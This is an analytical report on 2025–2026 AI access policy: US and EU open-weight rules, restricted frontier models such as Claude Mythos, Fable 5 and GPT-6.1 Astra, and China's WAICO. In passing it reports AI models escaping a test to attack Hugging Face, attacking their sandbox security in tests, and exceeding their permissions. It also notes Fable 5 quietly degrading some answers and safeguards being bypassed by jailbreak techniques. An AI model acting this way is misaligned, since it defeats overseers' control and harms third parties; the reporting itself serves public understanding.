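The United States and the European Union have so far left most open weights unrestricted. In a July 2024 report ordered by President Biden, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, found too little evidence to justify restrictions. It advised the government to monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew. The US export rule of January 2025 exempted published weights, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged developers to publish weights, partly so that American models would become the world's standard.

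The NTIA had invited public comments in early 2024. Anyone, including a researcher in Uganda, could send one, but the agency did not have to follow any of them. This counts as consultation on Arnstein's ladder, and it favours organisations that follow American rule-making closely and have staff to write submissions. According to Gomes, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, proposed measures for the 2025 plan, including continuous licensing of chips for the most advanced AI and controls tied to the chips' location. These measures would have affected every country that imports such chips.

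The EU's AI Act of 2024 exempts developers of free and open-source models from preparing some of the documents required of other developers. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations unless the developer shows otherwise. The Act's rough tiers therefore determine a developer's duties but not who may download the model.

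Researchers in low-income countries gain a little from these rules, since they can read the published summaries too. A team that makes minor changes to an open model does not take on the original developer's duties. Selling the result is riskier, because under the EU's revised product liability directive, a company that substantially modifies software and sells it in Europe can be liable for defects as its manufacturer. A start-up in Kigali could be liable for faults it had no means of finding.

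The European Parliament and the governments of the 27 EU member states adopted the Act. None of those states is a low-income country, so no low-income country had a vote. Low-income countries benefited from the American and European decisions to leave weights available, but they did not bring about either decision and could not prevent its reversal.

Developing countries have influenced technology rules before by acting together. Abungu and colleagues cite the dispute over patents and medicines, in which these countries argued that public health mattered more than intellectual property and affected how the international rules developed. They expect that a shared argument about AI could have similar force, but worry that if developing countries agree that highly capable AI is essential to their growth, those countries may oppose restrictions that would have protected them.

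## The frontier models held back in 2026 and who decided

In 2026, governments and companies argued most about models whose weights had not been published. Anthropic and OpenAI, the American developers of Claude and GPT, controlled the weights, so the disputes were about who could query the models and for what. Either a company or the US government made each decision, usually on evidence that few outsiders could check.

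### Claude Mythos Preview

In early April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software. It gave access only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names eleven outside partners, all American, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations got access.

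Anthropic based this decision on its own tests, in which the model had found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's makers. The partners' experience supports the decision, as they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 2 June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

That day Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, without naming them. The Financial Times listed 15 countries, citing one person familiar with the matter, and Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners* repeats the list. Fourteen are high-income countries in Europe, Asia, North America and Oceania, and the other is India, a lower-middle-income country.

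Anthropic chose organisations for which a successful attack on their software would cause a catastrophe. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a reasonable way to ration a scarce tool, but it works against small countries. Malawi has little more than 20 million people, so even an attack on its whole health system would affect far fewer than 100 million.

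Malawi still benefits when a Glasswing partner repairs software that Malawians use, such as Linux. But these repairs don't fix flaws in a tax or payment system that local programmers wrote.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released its next model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few Glasswing partners.

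Three days later, at 5:21 p.m., the US government sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

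The evidence was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from a Chinese open-weight series, could find the same flaws. If Anthropic was right, the foreigners whom the order kept from using Fable 5 could already download a model with this ability.

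Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, reached a similar one after Anthropic showed her the report. She called the government's response "way out of line" with the research, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

American organisations regained access first. On 26 June the US government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of reportedly about 100 US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

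By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. It had also promised the US government early access to important new models, staff to work with government testers, and computing power for the tests. The settlement included no such promises to other governments. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but this gave Britain no say in whether its people could keep using the model, and they lost access along with everyone else.

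African governments had even less involvement. They learned about the order from the news three days later, as Yasmine Abdillahi writes in the Atlantic Council's *When the plug gets pulled*. The immediate harm was small, since few institutions anywhere had come to depend on models that new. She worries more about the next order, and considers four ways to prepare:

- African governments could require developers to run models on local servers, but US export controls can reach an American company's servers anywhere.
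- They could buy from Chinese companies, which would replace one foreign dependence with another.
- They could build shared African computing power, which might take five to ten years.
- They could negotiate together, through the African Union or regional bodies, for a part in discussions about restoring access.

Abdillahi considers joint negotiation the most urgent, though she accepts that African institutions may move slowly. That is a serious difficulty, because only 18 days passed between the order and its withdrawal. African governments would need to agree on a position before the next order and have something Washington or the developers wanted.

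Individual users have a quicker remedy in models that run on their own phones, out of reach of a directive from Washington. *Borrow the Ceiling While Building Africa's Artificial Intelligence Floor* (Vota, 2026) recommends that Africans download and adapt such models. The June order would not have affected a health worker using one.

### OpenAI's Astra models

The US government also intervened in an OpenAI release that June, asking the company to limit its new GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners at first, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). OpenAI told the government who those partners were, the Hindustan Times reported.

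OpenAI set the limits on its next model, GPT-6 Astra, under its own safety policy. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in the model. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the "critical" rating. A model gets this rating if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without human help.

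The evidence came from OpenAI's own tests and from experts who assessed Astra. In one assessment, the model found a way to take over a computer when the computer's browser opened a web file. In another test, it found and used two previously unreported flaws.

OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later with safeguards against advanced hacking requests. It reserved the model's full abilities for a small group of testers. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features* that these testers include the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name the companies. It planned to admit more defenders later through Daybreak Blue, a programme that gives approved security teams a model with fewer restrictions. CyberScoop also describes a Daybreak Red tier for people who test systems by attacking them.

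Governments close to Washington had an advantage here too. According to The Jerusalem Post, OpenAI briefed US federal agencies, US states and the Five Eyes countries when it launched an earlier hacking model, GPT-5.4-Cyber. The Five Eyes is an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

OpenAI went further with the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, and shelved the public release it had planned for October (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). In internal safety tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it had permission to do. This seems a good reason to hold back a model that can break into computers. But OpenAI ran the tests and made the decision, so the public has to trust its account of how serious the fault was.

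### Approved users in low-income countries

Neither the companies nor the news reports above name any approved user in a low-income country. There may still have been some, because OpenAI kept its testers' names private and Anthropic named only a few of its partners.

Admission has become easier since then. By November 2026 the latest restricted model was Mythos 5.2, which organisations can get only through a verification programme, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers in the programme for security work.

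| Tier | Who may apply | What applicants must show | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Identity or business registration, basic account security, and a description of their security work | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Stricter security, plus evidence such as professional accreditation or certified testers | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | Permission to test critical systems such as power grids; Anthropic reviews applications with the US government | Up to 25 |

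A security researcher in Kampala could apply for the lowest tier with a passport, a phone camera and a paid subscription, if Anthropic offers its service in Uganda. Anthropic aims to answer applications within two days. Queries are cheap. At $40 per million output tokens, 600 answers of 500 tokens each would cost $12. The higher tiers are harder to reach because small firms in poor countries are less likely to have certified testers or an accreditation.

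The programme is for people who protect or test software, so a safety research team that wanted to study Mythos itself might not qualify. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

Organisations can also benefit from Mythos without using it directly. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced security products that run the model in the background and give customers a finished result, such as a suggested repair. The company also offered $35 million in credits to help secure open-source software. These measures could help a hospital, but researchers can learn little about a model's safety from its software repairs.

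Some people in low-income countries could not officially use even Anthropic's ordinary models. Until September 2026, anyone who opened Claude in the Democratic Republic of Congo, which has more than 100 million people, saw a notice that it was unavailable there. *The Quiet Competence of Being “Late” to the AI Party* (Mbaya, 2026) reports that some people used software to disguise their location, at the risk of losing their accounts. The country's digital ministry then announced that Claude was officially available, after what it called outreach to Anthropic. CENSWEB, a Congolese organisation, had also campaigned for access.

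Either effort may have persuaded Anthropic, which would be a rare case of people in a low-income country changing a developer's decision. Mbaya could not find out whether either had, because neither the ministry nor Anthropic explained what had changed. She argues that the lack of published criteria was itself a problem, since a government that doesn't know why its country is excluded cannot tell what to fix. Anthropic may have had good legal or commercial reasons for the exclusion, but it publishes only a list of supported countries, without explaining why a particular country is left off.

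### Meta's change of policy

Users of open weights need no such approval, but they depend on company policy, and Meta changed its policy twice in 2026. For years, Meta's Llama models were the best-known American open-weight series. In April 2026 Meta replaced Llama 4 with Muse Spark (Axios, *Meta debuts Muse Spark*, 2026) and did not release the new model's weights. People who had downloaded Llama kept their copies, but Meta gave them no comparable open successor.

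Four months later Meta published the weights of another model, Muse Glimmer. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, also urged the US government to lower barriers to open models, according to the Hindustan Times' *Meta's newest open-weight AI model 'Muse Glimmer' launched* (2026). A research group that had planned a three-year project around Meta's models would have had to reconsider its plans twice in one year.

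### How far open models trail

The best argument against worrying about frontier models being held back is that open models soon catch up. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models trailed closed ones by about four months. In July the UK AI Security Institute put the gap at four to seven months for cyber tasks. Both estimates are lower than Epoch's earlier one of six months to a year.

If the British estimate held for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in early April, an open model with similar hacking skills would appear between early August and early November. Anthropic expected a longer delay, predicting in June that many other companies would have models of that class within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027.

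Prices support the argument too. Mustafa Ehsan, whose firm Convly tracks the price and performance of 33 models, calculated that work costing a Nigerian start-up $1,750 a month on a premium American model would cost about $21 on one of the cheapest capable alternatives. In Nairametrics' *Why Africa doesn't need to build frontier AI models first* (2026), he said that intelligence was "no longer the binding constraint" for a small company. He is probably right about start-ups that want to answer customers' questions or summarise documents. A four-month-old model can do that work, and the saving could pay for staff.

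Comparisons of available models leave out those that developers keep to themselves, such as GPT-6.1 Astra, so the gap between the best model inside a company and the best one a researcher can download is probably longer than four months. This gap matters more to researchers who want to influence a release.

### What researchers can learn from an older model

Researchers can still learn a great deal from a model that is a few months behind the frontier. Models from different companies share many faults because the companies use similar training methods. A team that finds that an open model does not reliably refuse harmful requests in Luganda has good reason to suspect the same fault in the newest closed model, and can prepare a test for it. The team can also study the open model's internal workings, which it could not learn about by querying Astra.

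But an open model that arrives later cannot provide evidence in time for the decision to release a frontier model. OpenAI first warned about Astra's hacking ability on 7 August and began releasing the model 27 days later. If open models trail by four months, the first comparable one would arrive in January 2027, and a study of it could inform only later decisions.

Some tests also need a version of the model that the public never gets. OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking tasks and watched whether they would try to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, tried this in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI ran both models without their usual protections, so an outsider using the public versions could not repeat the comparison.

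Even paying customers may not know what they are testing. Fable 5 originally gave less effective help with some requests about developing frontier language models, and did not tell the user. Anthropic had disclosed this in its technical documentation, but after an outcry it apologised and made the limits visible (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). A researcher who ran into the hidden limit might have concluded that the model lacked the skill, the reverse of the Hausa tests, where a lack of skill looked like refusal. Someone who runs an open model on her own computer can at least be sure that the provider is not adding such a limit between her question and the answer.

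Developers also know much more about how they trained their models. OpenAI credits Astra's better behaviour to changes at several stages of training, including more careful grading of its answers. Researchers would need earlier versions of Astra and its training records to find out which change helped, and they cannot get either from another company's open model.

Outsiders also have limited access to records of accidents. In July 2026 OpenAI models broke out of a test and attacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face, which OpenAI discovered only about a week later. One of the models involved had never been released, and OpenAI has since deactivated it, so outsiders cannot repeat the experiment. They have to rely on OpenAI's account and on reports by the few groups that could examine the records. One of these groups, METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, published its investigation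 in August.

### Who sits in the new arrangements for oversight

Developers have started to offer some outsiders a closer look. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes independent evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of development, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to hosting evaluators without waiting for other companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same, according to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

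If their agreements allow it, embedded evaluators could see unreleased models, training decisions and accident records. That access makes the proposal the most promising of the new arrangements for researchers in poor countries. An evaluation group could hire a specialist in Hausa or in East African payment systems without waiting for a government to win a seat. But the two companies' promises do not include reserved places for such specialists. It also matters who chooses the evaluators and whether they can publish findings the company dislikes.

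The White House accord of 29 September is much narrower. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and unenforceable in court. All the signatories are American. An auditor could find faults that matter as much in Malawi as in California, but the accord gives Malawi no right to see the findings or ask for an investigation.

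Four days earlier, the United States had announced a channel for discussing AI incidents with China and a regular dialogue on the most advanced systems. The next exchange was due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two countries build most of the leading models, so an agreement between them could do more for safety than one among a hundred countries that build none. But the two governments could also end up setting the terms of access for everyone else.

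### Pacing and gatekeeping

Pakistan raised this concern at the UN Security Council on 23 September, at a meeting where Altman also spoke. Its foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, took seriously the calls to slow frontier AI but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". He meant that a few countries or companies could use a slowdown to control who gets the technology.

Nigeria went further the next day at the General Assembly. Delivering President Bola Tinubu's statement, Vice President Kashim Shettima said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." He acknowledged that people could use AI to wage war, but stressed its value for health care, education and farming. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) includes both statements.

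Pakistan and Nigeria are lower-middle-income countries, so they do not represent the poorest countries. The Democratic Republic of Congo, which is low-income, also warned of an "intelligence divide", and its prime minister linked AI infrastructure to minerals such as cobalt. The country is the world's largest cobalt producer, which may give it bargaining power.

The security case for limiting access to models such as Mythos is still strong. Anthropic reports that finding software flaws is now easier than checking and repairing them. If Anthropic had published Mythos Preview's weights in April, attackers could have used it against a thinly staffed hospital in Malawi long before repairs arrived. Most of what Shettima wants from AI does not require a model that can break into computers. Fable 5 offered the general abilities of Mythos 5 while blocking the most dangerous requests.

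But the hospital also needs help during an attack. During the July attack, Hugging Face tried to defend itself with Anthropic's models, which were too cautious and refused. It used a Chinese open model instead, Forlini reported. A lesser-known organisation might have even more trouble convincing a provider that it was the victim.

The security case therefore supports limiting particular abilities for months. It does not require the developer or the US government alone to choose who is exempt. Developers could publish their reasons for excluding a country, reserve places for defenders in small countries, and let an outside body hear appeals. These steps would meet much of Pakistan's objection while keeping the weights private.

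## China's open models and the World AI Cooperation Organization

Hugging Face could use a Chinese model during the July attack without anyone's approval because the developer had published the weights. That same month, Chinese officials promoted open models to the governments of poorer countries and invited them to help found an international body for AI. A low-income country that accepted both would have a capable model on its own machines and a seat in the new body alongside the government that regulates the model's developer. Anyone can download the model and see what it does, but the value of the seat is harder to judge because the founders have said little about how the body will make decisions.

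### Open source as a development tool

China made its case for open-source AI in Geneva at the AI for Good summit, a United Nations technology meeting, in the second week of July 2026. Semafor's *China pitches the world on open-source AI* (2026) summarises the implicit argument that the most advanced American models can be restrictive and expensive, while open-source tools can help lower-income countries develop. Yu Xiaohui, who heads a Chinese government think tank, told a panel hosted by the Chinese government that open source was "good for all countries and all groups and all people". Officials from Russia, Pakistan, Zambia and the Maldives, none of which is a low-income country, also spoke.

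Yu's think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, also launched a testing initiative at the summit. It asked organisations worldwide to pool their benchmarks and their ability to evaluate models, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). This part of the offer is the most relevant to safety research. A team with 300 dangerous requests in Luganda could contribute them, and Chinese testers might then run them on new models. But sharing tests doesn't oblige DeepSeek or Alibaba, which makes Qwen, to fix the problems that testers find.

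President Xi Jinping also announced 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars for developing countries, and cooperation with regional bodies including the African Union, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). An equal split among about 130 low- and middle-income countries would give each fewer than 40 places. That many trained officials could still make a large difference to a small ministry, particularly if some of them learned to test models as well as use them.

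The leaders of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that also includes low-income Ethiopia, had already endorsed open-source cooperation in a July 2025 statement on AI governance. Such statements do not require companies to publish anything. The *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference*, published by Jiemian, calls open source a vital route to inclusive AI development but adds that countries should "respect the independent choices of enterprises". Alibaba could therefore stop publishing its models without going against the policy China promoted at the Shanghai conference.

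### How many people use Chinese models

The most widely quoted figure for Africa comes from Microsoft's AI Economy Institute, which estimated in January 2026 that use of DeepSeek there was two to four times as high as in other regions. The institute attributed this partly to DeepSeek's free chatbot and to promotion through partners such as Huawei. It bases its estimates on anonymised data from Microsoft's software, adjusted for each country's mix of devices, internet access and population.

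These adjustments matter a great deal in Africa, where most people go online by phone and many never use a Windows computer. The ratio doesn't measure how common DeepSeek is. If 1% of people used it elsewhere, the estimate would put African use at 2% to 4%. Microsoft, a large investor in OpenAI, also has a commercial interest in the subject.

The figure is also weak evidence about the use of open weights. Microsoft can detect people who visit a chatbot, but not a hospital running a downloaded copy on a private server. People who use DeepSeek's own app have only hosted access, and their questions go to the company's computers in China.

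Download counts come closer to measuring the use of open weights. Longpre and colleagues found in *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) that Chinese developers had overtaken American ones in Hugging Face downloads, with about 17% of the total against 16% in the year to August 2025. But a program that fetches the same file every night adds 365 downloads a year, while a single download can serve a whole university. The totals also don't show where users live, so they can't fill the gap for South Asia, which Microsoft didn't single out as a region of heavy DeepSeek use.

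Researchers in a low-income country can adapt a Chinese open model to local languages, as one Ugandan project shows. Sunbird AI, a non-profit organisation in Kampala, trained Alibaba's Qwen 3 further on Ugandan languages and published the results in 2025 as Sunflower, in versions with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters. The developers reported that Sunflower understood most Ugandan languages better than any other model. They needed no permission from Alibaba, and people in Uganda chose the languages and the added training data, although Alibaba had chosen everything that went into the original Qwen model.

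### Who joined the new organisation

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. For a year, no country announced that it would join. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries including China signed the founding agreement in Shanghai (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). The ministry names only six signatories: China, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia.

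Supercar Blondie, a motoring and technology website, gives a full list of members in *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries*. The list is consistent with two better sources. It contains 10 African and 12 Asian countries, the same numbers that Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. It also includes the six members named in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established*, a 2026 notice from RCC, a regional telecommunications body.

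Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November China counted 38 founding members. These sources name 37 of them, which the table sorts by World Bank income group.

| Income group | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Low | Ethiopia, Mozambique, Sudan |
| Middle | Algeria, Belarus, Brazil, Cambodia, Cameroon, China, Cuba, Dominica, Georgia, Indonesia, Iran, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Lesotho, Malaysia, Myanmar, Nicaragua, Pakistan, Senegal, Serbia, South Africa, Tajikistan, Tanzania, Togo, Uzbekistan, Vietnam, Zambia |
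| High | Brunei, Oman, Russia |
| Unclear | "Congo", Venezuela |

The World Bank does not classify Venezuela by income because it lacks data. "Congo" could be the Republic of the Congo, a lower-middle-income country, or the Democratic Republic of Congo, a low-income one. At least three of the 25 low-income countries have therefore signed, if the list is right about Mozambique. Togo signed a few weeks after it left the low-income group. Sudan has been in a civil war since 2023, so its government can probably give little attention to AI standards.

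Ethiopia's membership is the best documented of the three. According to Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026), its innovation minister, Belete Molla, signed in Shanghai, and his ministry said that joining reflected the country's commitment to AI and to international cooperation on technology. The ministry also praised WAICO's aim of making AI beneficial, safe and fair. It gave these general reasons but did not mention any decision that Ethiopia hoped to influence.

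Cameroon's telecommunications minister, Minette Libom Li Likeng, said that African countries must not merely use technology made elsewhere or passively accept rules written without them, according to Africtelegraph's *Le Cameroun rejoint la WAICO, nouvelle organisation mondiale de l'IA*. She also asked for partnerships in research, finance and infrastructure.

### What the organisation can do

WAICO's stated purpose is to promote cooperation on AI and the global governance of AI, and to guide its development in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". RCC lists its main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source software. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*, a Russian news report on the agreement, adds that WAICO will help countries exchange technology, align national strategies,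 and run joint research and education projects.

None of these accounts describes a role for WAICO in testing models before release, investigating accidents or ordering developers to delay a model. Safety is among its aims, but the functions they describe mostly concern spreading AI. In a statement from the Shanghai conference, the chair went further on safety, asking leading AI companies to proceed with prudence and put guardrails on their language models. The chair also called for AI agents to have clear limits and traceable behaviour. These requests don't bind companies or set rules for WAICO.

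In July, Africtelegraph reported that WAICO's budget, decision-making bodies and formula for members' contributions were still unspecified. It warned that signing did not guarantee Cameroon money or computing power, which would depend on the programmes WAICO adopted and the conditions attached to them.

China ratified the agreement in early November, before any other country. When the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced this on 9 November, he still spoke of preparations to establish WAICO, Cao and Sun (2026) report in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, written for the state news agency Xinhua. He said the organization would concentrate on practical cooperation and training for the Global South.

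The date the agreement takes effect is less clear. Klerk.ru says it enters into force on 26 November 2026, but gives the same date for the Russian government resolution accepting it. Klerk.ru may have confused these two separate events.

### How a small member could change a decision

No published rule yet shows how a small member could change a WAICO decision. The chair's statement lists equality and extensive consultation among the organisation's principles. Equality could mean one vote per country or only that every country may speak, a difference that would matter a great deal to Ethiopia.

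Suppose Ethiopia proposed a technical standard under which chatbots sold to member governments must pass a safety test in the buyer's main languages. Researchers have already shown that models handle harmful requests unreliably in Amharic, so Ethiopia would have evidence to present. What happened next would depend on the voting rule:

- If each of the 38 founding members had one vote and a simple majority decided, Ethiopia would need 20 votes. The 13 African signatories could supply 13 of them, so they would need seven partners.
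- If decisions needed two-thirds, 26 members would have to agree. The 13 African signatories could block any proposal together, because only 25 members would be left, but they would need as many partners again to pass their own.
- If decisions needed consensus, Ethiopia could in principle block a standard alone. So could China.
- If votes depended on financial contributions, China would probably have the largest share and Ethiopia one of the smallest.

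Even a successful vote might have little effect on developers. Alibaba is subject to Chinese law, so a WAICO standard would bind it only if China made the standard compulsory or members wrote it into their purchasing rules. Purchasing rules are the more promising route for small countries. Alibaba would find a language test much harder to ignore if Indonesia, Brazil, Pakistan and Ethiopia all required it than if Ethiopia alone did.

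The Business Times' *Waico*, an opinion article from Singapore, argues that the organisation could shape how the world uses AI without any formal authority. It notes that Western observers tend to dismiss WAICO as a show, and that no member of the G7 or the European Union has signed. Their absence limits the organisation's reach, since the American developers of the most restricted models are outside it. But officials who train in Shanghai, buy systems built to WAICO's standards and learn to test them with Chinese tools would probably bring the same practices into their own countries' rules. Whoever designs the courses and standards would have most of this influence.

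### A second supplier or a second dependence

Supporters of China's offer can argue that it gives poorer countries bargaining power. A ministry that can switch to Qwen does not have to accept an American supplier's terms, and can ask for a lower price or better support in its own languages. Critics reply that the country merely replaces dependence on companies in California with dependence on companies in Hangzhou, where DeepSeek and Alibaba are based. Both arguments are partly right, and which one fits depends on what the country takes from China.

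#### Licences

The licences of the leading Chinese models compare well with those of their American rivals. DeepSeek published R1 under the MIT licence, and Alibaba published most of the Qwen 3 models under the Apache 2.0 licence. Both licences, which software developers have used for decades, let anyone run, change and sell the model without paying. The Apache licence's permission is perpetual and irrevocable under its own terms. Meta's Llama licence was stricter: it listed forbidden uses and required very large companies to ask for permission.

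Neither licence gives users the training data or any right to the next model. Alibaba has already kept some of its strongest models closed, including Qwen3-Max in 2025, and offers them only through its own servers.

Users of Alibaba's models can switch to other Chinese ones, since DeepSeek and the maker of Kimi also publish weights. But a Chinese export rule on model weights could at once stop all three companies from publishing them. China has issued no such rule, and its diplomacy would suffer badly if it did.

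#### Local hosting

A country that downloads the weights of a Chinese open model can run it in Addis Ababa or Nairobi without sending any data to China. This is the strongest evidence against the charge that China's offer only creates a new dependence.

Most people who use DeepSeek in Africa probably use the app, which gives them none of this protection. Local hosting also requires chips, which usually come from Nvidia, so a university in Ethiopia that runs a Chinese model on American chips depends on both countries for upgrades. China would like to supply the chips as well. InfoCom reports that at the Shanghai conference Huawei showed the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which links many of its chips for use in large data centres.

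A government that bought a complete AI system from one country would find it much harder to switch suppliers than one that only downloaded a model. An office can replace one downloaded model with another in days if its software allows it, but replacing a data centre, the engineers' training and a maintenance contract may take years. A government that wants to keep its bargaining power should therefore be more willing to accept Chinese weights than a complete Chinese system.

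#### Influence over design and safety testing

Outsiders have little influence over how Chinese developers build and test their models. Chinese rules issued in 2023 require AI services for the public to uphold "core socialist values", and the country's best-known models avoid subjects such as the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square or repeat the official line on them. Users in Malawi had no say in these restrictions, though users with enough skill and money can reverse some of them by retraining a model. Perplexity, an American company, retrained DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025 to answer questions on these subjects and published the altered weights, but this did not change other people's copies of R1.

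Safety settings matter more to most users. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's testing body, reported that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of clearly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards. The American models it tested complied with 8%. The centre is not a neutral judge, because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American AI abroad. But the DeepSeek model's weights are public, so a laboratory in Kampala could repeat the test without asking the American or Chinese government.

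None of the African and South Asian studies that found faults in Qwen models reports that Alibaba changed anything as a result.

The closest example of outside users influencing a developer comes from Singapore. In 2025 AI Singapore, a government-backed programme, chose Qwen as the basis for a new version of its Southeast Asian language model, SEA-LION, and Alibaba helped with the training. AI Singapore supplied regional data and could negotiate directly with Alibaba. But the work was on a separate regional model, and Singapore is a rich country with a substantial AI budget. Sunbird AI did similar work in Uganda, but on a finished Qwen model and without the same influence over Alibaba.

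### What the United States offers

The American export programme, which President Trump created by executive order in July 2025, supports sales of complete AI systems. Groups of companies propose packages of chips, data centres, models, security and applications, and name the countries where they want to sell them. US officials choose which packages receive government support, such as loans and diplomatic help. The buyer's government can negotiate or refuse a contract, but it has no vote on which packages receive support.

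| Question | Chinese weights run locally | DeepSeek's own chatbot | Package under the American programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop existing use? | Nobody in practice | DeepSeek | The provider or the US government, except for any open weights included |
| Where does the model run? | On any suitable computer the user controls | On DeepSeek's computers | In a local or foreign data centre, depending on the contract |
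| Who chooses the next version? | The Chinese developer | DeepSeek | The American developer |

A well-chosen American package could still serve a ministry better than a free model. It would come with working hardware and technical support, which many institutions in low-income countries need more than another model. But the US government could cut off access, a risk that became obvious in June 2026, when a single letter from the government cut off everyone who used Anthropic's newest models. Cameron Kerry of Brookings argued in July that the embargo had damaged the administration's hopes of exporting American AI.

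American companies also publish weights. A country that downloads Meta's Muse Glimmer has about as much independence as one that downloads Qwen, apart from differences in their licences. For a user who wants to keep control, the choice between open and closed weights matters more than the developer's nationality.

The US government also has its own initiative, Pax Silica, to secure supplies of chips, AI technology and rare earths. Tanner and colleagues report that it had 24 signatories after a summit in Washington in June. Ten had just joined, including Germany, Chile, Panama and the European Union, and none of the ten is a low-income country. The State Department planned three funding agreements of between $1 million and $50 million, starting with a pilot project at Panama's ports. The money is for moving goods securely and gives members no say over American models.

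### Why members may not act as a bloc

Three weeks after Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica as one of its ten new members, its deputy prime minister signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai. Kazakhstan evidently saw no need to choose between the two. This fits a prediction in a report from Fudan University in Shanghai that countries of the Global South will coordinate on single issues rather than form a third bloc beside the United States and China.

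When Fudan University released a set of reports at the Shanghai conference, its vice-president, Chen Zhimin, said they would present the perspective of China and the Global South together, according to a broadcast published by the university. Fudan also announced a programme for visiting scholars from the Global South, which could let a few researchers share their views with people who advise the Chinese government. But China's interests often differ from those of poorer countries. For example, Ethiopia would gain from a binding rule that developers must fix faults that appear when their models are used in Amharic, while Alibaba would have to pay for the fixes.

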